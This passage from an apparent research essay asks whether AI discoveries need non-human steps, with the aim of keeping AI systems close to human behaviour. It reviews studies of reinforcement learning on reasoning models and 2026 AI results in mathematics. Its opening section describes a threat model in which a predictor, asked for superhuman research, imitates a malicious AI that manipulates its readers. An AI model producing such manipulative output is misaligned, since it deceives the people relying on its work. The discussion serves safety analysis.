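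This comes closer than Yudkowsky's or Byrnes's arguments to showing that a system needs non-human steps, but it is a claim about efficiency. Even if a computer can prove a theorem in an hour by a non-human method, ordinary reasoning may still prove it in a year. Whether the delay matters depends on how many rivals use the faster method.

### When a predictor expects an AI author

Designers who want more than people have achieved might give a language model the title and opening of a paper that solves a famous problem, and let it predict the rest. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes how this may go wrong. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game was almost certainly played by a computer. A model asked to predict such a game in 2022 should therefore predict a computer's moves. Likewise, the better the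 research designers request, the more likely the model is to predict what an AI would have written.

Suppose a model expects that AI wrote one in a thousand of the papers it might have to predict. Suppose also that one human paper in a million solves the problem, compared with one AI paper in a hundred. Among the papers that solve it, AI papers outnumber human ones ten to one, so the model should predict an AI author about 91% of the time. If the designers instead request a result found in one human paper in a thousand and one AI paper in ten, the figure falls to about 9%.

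The same thing happens if the designers make no special request and simply generate many papers, keeping only those that solve the problem. About 91% of the papers they keep will be imitations of AI. If a base policy was learned from text that AI partly wrote, a quantilizer or best-of-n selection can therefore stay close to that policy while drifting away from human behavior. The paper considers removing AI-written text from the training data, but warns that the removal would have to be thorough, and that a sufficiently capable AI could still influence what people write.

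The paper gives a small example from a version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. The model wrote a bland article about the future of AI and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". When the author had to be named at the beginning instead, the model gave the name Sophia. It may have answered "an AI writer" after writing the article because the text read like something an AI would produce. But OpenAI had also trained this model to follow instructions, which might have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

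A model that imitates an AI author is dangerous if that author is malicious. Asked for a complete solution to the alignment problem, a model might predict that the most likely author is an AI trying to manipulate its readers, and write what that AI would write. The model could do harm this way without being superintelligent itself. The paper presents this analysis less confidently for models trained with reinforcement learning, since they may no longer be pure predictors.

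The paper's safest recommendation is to ask the predictor for less. It sets the highest level that designers could hope to reach safely at what any group of very capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. That is far above what most research groups achieve, and the hope is that it will be enough to align the next generation of systems. The problem of AI authors therefore shows that a predictor may stop imitating people when its designers ask for more than people could plausibly do, not that valuable work has to be non-human.

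Reaching that level would still be awkward. If designers feed a year's worth of predicted research back into the model, its input will show a year of progress appearing overnight, which again suggests that an AI did the work. The paper concludes that this rules out most schemes in which copies build on each other's results, and recommends running separate predictions side by side. But each additional prediction adds another chance of imitating a malicious AI. If each of 5,000 predictions has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 39%.

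## Whether reinforcement learning takes language models beyond what they could already produce

A language model trained only to predict human writing roughly imitates the people who wrote it. Developers usually then apply reinforcement learning, which makes the model much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers can compare the two versions to see whether the model now solves problems it could never have solved before reinforcement learning. If it doesn't, reinforcement learning has mostly made existing answers more common, and a system that stays close to its base policy may lose little capability. The system loses more by staying close if reinforcement learning does make new solutions possible.

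Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and the algorithm makes the correct answers more likely. The program checks mathematics by comparing the final answer with a key, and software by running the code against a set of tests.

### Giving a model many attempts

A model's accuracy on a single attempt does not show whether it could ever solve a problem. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

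1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts adds almost nothing to pass@1, but 1,024 attempts will include at least one success 64% of the time. If training only makes existing solutions more common, the trained model should lead when each model gets one attempt, and the base model should catch up as the number of attempts grows. If the trained model still leads after many attempts, training has probably enabled it to find solutions that the base model produces extremely rarely or never.

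Exactly k attempts give a noisy estimate of pass@k, so researchers usually have the model make more than k attempts and calculate the share of all possible groups of k that contain a success. If one of four attempts is correct, for example, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimated pass@2 is 50%.

A high k also makes a model more likely to reach a right answer by chance. Answers to the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

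### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and six problem sets ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME. The largest k, the number of answers sampled per problem, was 128 or 1,024, depending on the problems and the model. They also tested programming and questions about images.

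The trained models did better when k, the number of attempts per problem, was low. When k was in the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually did better. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

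| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning made one model almost three times as accurate on a single attempt but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. On the 2024 AIME, the trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, while its base model solved those 19 and four others.

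The shrinkage did not always occur. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on the 821 problems, three of the trained models finished slightly above the base model at k = 256, and all six did on an easier set of problems.

To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had reached at least one correct answer by sound reasoning on 24 of 25 such problems in the school arithmetic set, and on five of six in a set of AIME problems chosen to be hard to guess. Programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern as mathematics.

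By contrast, a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, still solved many more problems than its base model as the number of attempts allowed per problem grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that learning from a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning, whereas the reinforcement learning methods of the time made a model better at finding answers it could already produce.

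### Sampling the base model differently

If training mostly concentrates probability on answers the base model already favors, the same effect may be achievable without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and then rescales the results. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely.

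Lowering the temperature, as in the chess experiments described earlier, does something similar to each token, but it affects whole answers differently. Suppose there are three possible answers: one begins with A and has a probability of 40%, and two begin with B and have probabilities of 30% each. Raising only the first token's probabilities to the fourth power favors B, which starts 60% of answers, so the model picks A only 16% of the time. Raising the probabilities of complete answers to the fourth power makes the model pick A 61% of the time, because A starts the most likely single answer.

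No computer could list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it, and rewrites everything after that point. Without using a checker, it then keeps or rejects the new version based on how probable the old and new versions are under the base model. It repeats this many times as the answer grows.

For a 7-billion-weight model specialized in mathematics, accuracy on a single final answer was as follows. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

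| Test | Base model | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 49.6% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Programming | 32.9% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Graduate-level science | 27.8% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

When allowed many attempts at each problem, power sampling also solved as many of the mathematics problems as the base model, while the trained model solved fewer. The method requires the model to write almost nine times as much text for each answer.

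Power sampling relies on the probabilities the base model assigns, so it should fail when good answers are rare. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found such a failure on AIME problems. With a 4-billion-parameter model, power sampling solved 9.6% of the 2024 problems and 13.8% of the 2025 problems. Always choosing the most likely token did about as well or better, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved about 23% of each year's problems.

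Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the trained model's advantage. They let the base model write each answer, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This replaced only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement on 120 AIME problems. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% by itself. The trained model also often uses "Wait" to pause and check its work, but inserting the word at points fixed by a simple rule cut the base model's accuracy by more than half, so the benefit apparently depends on choosing the right token at the right point in the answer.

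In a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary changes of wording. This looks a lot like recombination, in which many unremarkable choices add up to a much better result. The combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% of the tokens is about 250 choices. If the base model would have made each of those choices one time in five, together they would take up about 400 nats of a KL budget. A KL limit on each step could easily allow them all, but a tight limit on the whole answer would not.

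### Why training cannot reward an answer that never appears

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model learns only from answers it has written. Many of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO, often with eight answers to each problem. GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward for all the answers to that problem, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If two of the eight answers are right, GRPO makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

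Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. If training returns to the problem 20 times and the model makes eight attempts each time, there is only a 1.6% chance that any of the 160 attempts produces a correct answer to reward. If the model never produces a correct answer, the chance is zero. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a proof by Davis and Recht that no algorithm of this family can make progress in that case.

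*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that if training with a KL penalty reached the ideal result described earlier, pass@k would never fall for any k. The losses that Yue and colleagues found must therefore occur because real training departs from this ideal.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, suggest that this happens when training continues on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success, so more training on that problem cannot raise pass@256. The training still shifts probability toward the kinds of answer the model already gives most often, and rarer solutions are lost. In one experiment, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the problems raised average pass@1 on two tests from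 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Under the theoretical argument, training can also help indirectly. When an algorithm makes a wrong answer less likely, the probability it removes goes to other answers, including ones the model has not yet written. If one wrong answer falls from 99% to 90%, the combined probability of all others rises from 1% to 10%. Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, using a rule that penalizes every wrong answer. Its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's, even though these updates had no correct answers to reward.

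A model also uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one problem can make it more likely to solve another. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes training on a planned sequence of problems, or curriculum, because the problems that most require new reasoning otherwise provide no reward to learn from. Once training on easier problems enables the model to solve a harder one occasionally, ordinary reinforcement learning can make those solutions more frequent.

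### Training for longer

Short training might give a model too little time to find anything new. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues introduced ProRL, a method for much longer training, and argued that it expands what a model can do, especially in areas where the base model is weak. ProRL uses a KL penalty to limit the model's distance from a reference model, but occasionally resets the reference to the model's current state. For a restricted system, such resets would defeat much of the purpose of the limit, because each one lets the system move the same distance again, so its total distance from human behavior has no fixed maximum.

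Wu and colleagues, who include several of ProRL's developers, retested a ProRL model with 1.5 billion weights, giving it and its base model up to 16,384 attempts at each question in a collection of puzzles. The results varied a lot between puzzles.

| Puzzle | Base, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Most attempts allowed | Base, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
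| Coloring a network of 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet, a planning puzzle | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On the dice puzzle, the base model failed every question in its first four attempts but eventually solved them all, so a test that stopped at four would have made ProRL's ability look completely new. On Boxnet, ProRL was still well ahead of the base model after 16,384 attempts. Across about 3,400 questions in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, a later version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve.

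Some of the base model's failures would have been formatting errors. When asked for a palindrome, for example, it often put spaces between the letters, which the checking program rejected. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted such variations, so their comparison is fairer to the base model than the original.

Other work also suggests that short training mostly teaches models how to present their answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school arithmetic problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But 2,000 further training steps, after the model's progress had apparently stopped, raised its accuracy from 30% to 41% even when answers were marked without regard to format. The paper describes this as a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

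### Learning to combine skills

A model might also gain new abilities by learning to combine skills it already has. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with functions that transform strings of letters. If one function reverses a string and another repeats its last letter, applying them in turn changes "cat" to "tac" and then to "tacc". A model may know both functions and still fail to predict the result of applying one after the other. The paper concluded that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine functions they already know, and that this is a new skill.

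The effect also appears in larger models and more natural tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models with 4 to 30 billion weights on problems made by joining two existing problems, so that the second depended on the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, the largest model then averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 58% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the smallest averaged 69%, compared with 40%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models learned to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression with a required value. By reusing parts of the calculations they had learned, they could also handle more numbers than they had practiced with and expressions with unfamiliar structures.

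Other experiments found that models trained on separate skills did not automatically learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, teaching each skill separately. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill but almost always failed on problems that required both. Accuracy usually stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of solution.

*Select and Improve* (2026) questions the conclusion of Yuan and colleagues. Its models learned first from worked examples and then from reinforcement learning on problems with three to five linked parts. Reinforcement learning improved performance on these longer problems a lot when the worked examples included some two-part problems, but not at all when they covered only the separate skills. On this evidence, reinforcement learning can extend a habit of combining steps but cannot create it. This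 limit may matter less for large language models than for small experimental ones, because human writing is full of examples of people combining skills.

### Where the dispute stands

By the end of 2026, researchers had largely moved from asking whether reinforcement learning ever adds abilities to asking when it does. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gives the most useful explanation of why earlier studies disagreed. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the original training data covered the task thinly enough to leave room for improvement and the practice problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do reliably. This would explain why studies of ordinary mathematics and programming, which the original data cover heavily, find few new abilities, while studies of unfamiliar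 puzzles often find more.

The evidence from larger models is mixed. Wu and colleagues compared a trained model with 14 billion weights with its base model on almost 3,000 questions. The trained model could solve 8 that the base model couldn't, but could no longer solve 23 that the base model could, so training changed little in either direction. *KARL* (2026) used GLM 4.5 Air, a considerably larger model, for tasks that involve interacting with an environment over several steps. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the trained model's best of two attempts scored higher than the base model's best of sixteen. That is a large practical gain, but sixteen attempts are too few to establish what a model can't do. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all sixteen 85% of the time.

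New training methods might also reduce the losses. Chen and colleagues' method concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves. It matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on three of four mathematics tests, and raised it from 53% to 63% on the 2025 AIME. But that test has only 30 problems, so the improvement amounts to three problems.

Zhang and colleagues found further evidence that a trained model can have learned something useful even when its coverage is low. At 256 attempts, their base model and its trained version each solved about 61% of the AIME problems, while the combination of the two solved 67.5%. The combination was clearly better than the trained model, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could not produce, because no finite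 number of attempts can reveal every solution a model might produce.

### Absent or merely very rare

Since a typical language model gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, it has some chance of proving any theorem with a short enough proof. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion of capability as solving a problem that the base model could not solve even with unlimited attempts. Read literally, that definition rules out almost any expansion in a model that may choose any token. Yue and colleagues similarly note that even random typing would find a correct answer after an astronomical number of attempts.

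Failed attempts, whether by a model or a person, put only an upper limit on the chance of success, so they cannot show that the chance is zero. Wu and colleagues put that limit at about 1 in 2,700 per attempt after 8,192 independent failures, with 95% confidence.

Like the minimum-probability limits described earlier, the usual way of drawing answers can make a solution impossible even though the model gives it a probability above zero. Yue, Wu, Zhang, Chen and their colleagues all used a setting that keeps only the most likely tokens at each point, just enough to make up 95% of the probability. If the choices have probabilities of 60%, 36%, 3% and 1%, the last two never appear, however many attempts the model makes, so it can't produce a solution that requires either of them.

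For a restricted system, the rarity of a solution matters much more than whether its probability is exactly zero. If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a system with a KL budget of 5.5 nats can solve it every time, provided it can recognize the right answer. If the chance is 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, the system needs 69 nats, and no feasible number of attempts would find the answer by chance. A system under a fairly tight KL limit on whole answers could therefore have achieved much of what reinforcement learning did in the studies by Yue and colleagues.

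### A base model is not a person

These experiments measure how far a trained model has moved from its base model, whose output may be very different from what people would produce. The 4-billion-weight base model tested by Zhang and colleagues solved 10% of AIME problems on a single attempt. People wrote those problems and know how to solve all of them. When training enables the model to solve a problem it had never solved before, the model may be moving closer to what a good mathematician would do. A base model can also produce text that no person would write.

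Some of these base models imitate people only indirectly. ProRL started with a model that had learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning, so staying close to the starting model means staying close to another AI.

A person can also spend a week on a problem, look things up and discard a bad approach, while a base model in these tests usually writes one answer in a single pass. Solutions that the model almost never produces may be ordinary for a person with enough time. Designers who used such a model to estimate what humans would do could therefore forbid many things that people regularly do.

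Researchers need an answer key or a set of tests to mark a model's attempts, and people already know a solution to almost all of the problems used in these studies, so the studies do not test whether a model can find solutions that no person would have found. They can show whether training helps a model find solutions that it rarely or never found before.

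## What recent AI discoveries in mathematics and science were made of

In 2026 AI systems began to solve open problems, including some that mathematicians had worked on for decades. These results allow a more direct test of whether discoveries need steps that no person would take. The best cases come from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where the whole argument is written down and experts can say which steps they might have tried themselves. Laboratory discoveries are harder to analyze this way because they also depend on how cells or materials happened to respond.

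### How the unit distance disproof works

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a better arrangement and conjectured that no other could do much better. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. According to OpenAI (2026), the model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics, and the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

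Erdős also used a square grid, but he counted pairs at a longer distance and then shrank the grid until that distance was one. Going one step across and two steps up leads to a point √5 away. Swapping the two numbers or reversing directions gives seven more points at the same distance. At a distance of √65 there are 16 points, because 65 is both 1<sup>2</sup> + 8<sup>2</sup> and 4<sup>2</sup> + 7<sup>2</sup>. At √1105 there are 32, so each point well inside the grid has 32 partners instead of four.

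The doubling comes from the way certain primes split. Each grid point can be treated as a Gaussian integer, a number of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this system 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 equals (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 can give 4 + 7i or 8 − i, two different points at a distance of √65 from the origin. Every further prime that splits this way doubles the number of partners. But it also increases the distance, which requires a larger grid, and the small primes soon run out. The number of pairs therefore grows as n raised to a power that falls toward one as n grows.

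The power in the model's arrangement stays above one by a fixed amount. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that the power can be at least 1.014 for infinitely many values of n. The arrangement replaces the Gaussian integers with larger number systems in which a single prime splits into many pairs of factors. Sawin and eight other mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version, with comments from each, as *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One system they use contains i and the square roots of 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33. In that system, the prime 101 splits into 32 pairs of factors, so there are 2<sup>32</sup>, or about four billion, ways to choose one factor from each pair. The proof then uses larger and larger systems with the same prime.

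But the numbers in larger systems may lie further apart, and some choices of factors don't correspond to any number in the system. These losses could easily cancel the gain. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build an endless tower of number systems in which the losses stay manageable, and other mathematicians have since used such towers to design error-correcting codes.

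The last step is to turn the numbers back into points on the plane. Each number in a large system has many coordinates, and each coordinate is a point on a plane. The proof takes the numbers whose coordinates all stay within a fixed bound and keeps only one coordinate of each. In the type of system chosen, a number with length one in any coordinate has length one in all of them. Adding such a number to another therefore gives a new number that is close to the old one in every coordinate, and their points on the plane are exactly one unit apart.

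### Would an expert have taken the surprising step?

The surprising step is to let the number system grow while the primes stay fixed. A more natural idea is to pick one number system other than Erdős's and, as he did, use more and more primes in it. Sawin worked out that this gives Erdős's original result again, whichever system one picks. So a mathematician who tried it would have seen no sign that richer systems might help.

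Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had considered the decisive step, letting them grow, but did not pursue it. He describes this approach as "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, attributes the long delay to a combination of unlikely conditions. A good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, be willing to explore other number systems at length, and know enough number theory to find the towers. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, one in 10,000 would meet all four, which is as rare as Move 37.

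Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who wrote the paper would have found a counterexample themselves if somebody had brought them together to look for one, in about the time they spent studying the AI's counterexample. Nobody had a reason to do that. Arul Shankar calls the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious. If Wood and Shankar are right, people could have taken every step, and the novelty was in combining fields in a way that few people would have pursued for long enough.

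The judgments came after the fact, though. Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. A mathematician can also accept a step when reading it even if they were unlikely to have tried it, and the limits described earlier depend on what people would try.

Timothy Gowers, who leads a group at Cambridge working on automatic theorem proving, suggests a measure that comes closer to this. He would measure a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Here the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalize Erdős's grid, and to try number systems of growing size while limiting the size of the primes. Gowers counts the first hint as more than one bit, even though it sounds like a yes-or-no choice, because most experts were confident that the conjecture was true. If an expert would try to disprove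 it only one time in 16, for example, the hint is worth four bits.

Hint length can be converted into a KL budget. Suppose an expert needs 20 bits of hints, equivalent to the answers to 20 evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. Random guesses would all be right about once in a million attempts, so a system that always gets the answers right uses about 13.9 nats, on top of what the rest of the proof requires. Gowers speculates that the hints for this proof would be fairly short, but he gives no total. He guesses that an expert would have needed considerably more help to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, which relied on several surprising ideas.

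Shankar reports that the model spent most of its written reasoning looking for a counterexample, not trying to prove the conjecture. It ran quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked quite methodically once it reached the crucial idea. Its proof was more complicated than necessary. It used many primes and a delicate argument to control them, but Sawin saw after reading it that a single prime was enough.

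### A counterexample that looked like a miracle

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map is locally reversible, meaning that different inputs near each other always give different outputs. The conjecture was that the whole map must then be reversible.

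In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a map in three variables whose formula fits on three lines. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't determine the input. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Alpöge credited the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map, and Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

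*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post by the mathematician Terence Tao on the blog *What's new*, explains why finding such a map by trial and error looks hopeless. The determinant of a typical map of this size is a polynomial with more than a thousand terms. In a counterexample, all of them except the constant have to cancel, and the map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients in total to adjust.

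Mathematicians have since found a way to understand the map, which Tao presents using mostly the multiplication of polynomials. Suppose someone multiplies t − 1 by (t − 2)(t − 3). The product doesn't show which factor stood alone, because multiplying t − 2 or t − 3 by the other two factors gives the same result. So there are three ways to undo the multiplication. But if someone starts with t − 1 standing alone and changes all the factors very slightly, the product's roots are still close to 1, 2 and 3, and the one near 1 clearly belongs to the factor that stood alone. Apart from a question of scale that is easy to settle, multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not overall, which the conjecture ruled out.

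The remaining step is to choose a set of polynomials equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows that there are essentially three kinds to try, and that one of them works. He calls this a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

Starting with multiplication would therefore have taken at most three tries at this stage, while adjusting 360 coefficients at random might never have succeeded. The number of attempts a system needs depends heavily on how it represents the problem. A mathematician might well have taken every step in Tao's account, but people worked out that account after they had the answer. It shows that familiar steps can lead to the answer, but not whether Fable took them.

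### Ten thousand agents on a path people had opened

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow that obeys them could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the proof. They finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and they sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens along the way.

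Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a flow out of infinitely many layers. Tao (2026) describes how this works in related equations. One adds a small, rapidly varying ripple to an existing flow, and the flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates. One then adds an even finer ripple to the first. If each stage took half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages would fit into a finite time.

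By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used layers to produce a blowup in a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was too rough to meet the official terms of the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's agents supplied the missing step for Navier–Stokes by making the combined force smooth. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge had done the same for Euler shortly before, with a lot of help from AI.

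The most unusual idea in this case came from people. Most researchers in the area were using computer simulations and then proving that the errors were small enough. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation did not use computers, which made him and Córdoba outsiders in their field. A base policy modeled on the typical specialist would have given their approach a low probability, but one informed by their papers would have given it a much higher probability. Benjamin Antieau, a mathematician at Northwestern University quoted in The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), said that the AI had followed an approach that mathematicians had developed over many years.

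The agents contributed the missing step and a lot of work. If all 10,000 worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work for one person. OpenAI's staff managed some of this work. They asked some groups to prove that blowup never happens and others to prove that it can. When a group of nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other problems and showed them the solution. They also used another AI tool, Codex, to collect each group's best insights and pass them to the others. A human research director could have made all of these decisions, though probably not for 10,000 workers in four days.

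How much the agents had to start with is in dispute. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster has appeared to suggest that OpenAI benefited from the work he and Alpöge did with its models. OpenAI denies having seen that work but says it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If that data did help, the agents' own contribution would be smaller.

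In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blowup without any outside force, again with heavy use of AI. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, this proof also follows a route that experts had expected. The route is to calculate an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact solution lies close to it.

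The Straits Times also reports that Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and her team solved a simplified form of the problem with an AI model that did not build on earlier researchers' work. Anandkumar considers OpenAI's system more reliant on people in that sense. Her team's model was a neural network that combines data with the laws of physics. Its inner workings are hard to call human-like, but researchers run numerical software every day, so limiting AI to actions a human would take would probably have allowed it.

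### Proofs that few people have read

It is harder to judge what went into proofs that experts have not yet fully understood, such as recent ones about matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes about n<sup>3</sup> operations. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and nobody had ruled out an exponent of 2. In October and November 2026 OpenAI published proofs by an internal model that the exact exponent is 9/4.

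In *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, Kasanmascheff outlines the November proof that no method can do better than an exponent of 9/4. The proof starts with a seemingly unrelated task, checking whether a list contains repeats. A network can do this by sorting the list and comparing neighbors. If matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, we could compress many such networks into one that is smaller than any network able to do the job. Computer scientists often prove that something is impossible by converting one problem into another, so the plan is familiar. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was surprised that anything could prove an exponent above 2, which suggests that experts would not have expected this plan to succeed.

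The paper also contained a result that OpenAI had not announced. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it while reading. An intermediate step in the proof of the main theorem shows that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for repeats must grow faster than the length of the list. Researchers had been trying since the early 1970s to prove a bound of this kind for general circuits. Zamir says that the text is long and hard to follow, and that it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the result.

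The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is even less accessible. Alpöge produced it in November with an internal AI model. Tao writes that it exists only as an enormous file in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A very early analysis suggests that it uses the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory and geometry. That would make it another combination of existing theory, but mathematicians still have to extract the strategy from the file before they can tell whether anyone would have thought of it.

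### Which problems AI solves

These successes are an unrepresentative sample of what people want from research. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, points out that the best independent AI mathematics so far has come from systems that were run through whole lists of open problems and solved some of them. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a version of GPT-6 Astra made one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures. It resolved two, for about $20,000 in total. Further attempts, often with larger budgets, brought the number resolved to five and the total cost to more than $220,000.

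A longer search might have resolved the other 63 conjectures, or they might need a concept that nobody has, and we can't tell which from the failures. So the unit distance proof doesn't show that most open problems can be solved by combining two known fields. Litt's impression is that short, clever arguments seldom solve well-known problems without new theory, although he suspects that AI will soon find quite a few more that do.

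It also matters whether the result is a proof or a counterexample. Gowers first misheard the news and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. A computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. Bloom adds that the counterexample brought no powerful new geometric tools, whereas a proof probably would have. Since then AI has produced long proofs as well as counterexamples, so Gowers's relief may already be out of date. In May he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

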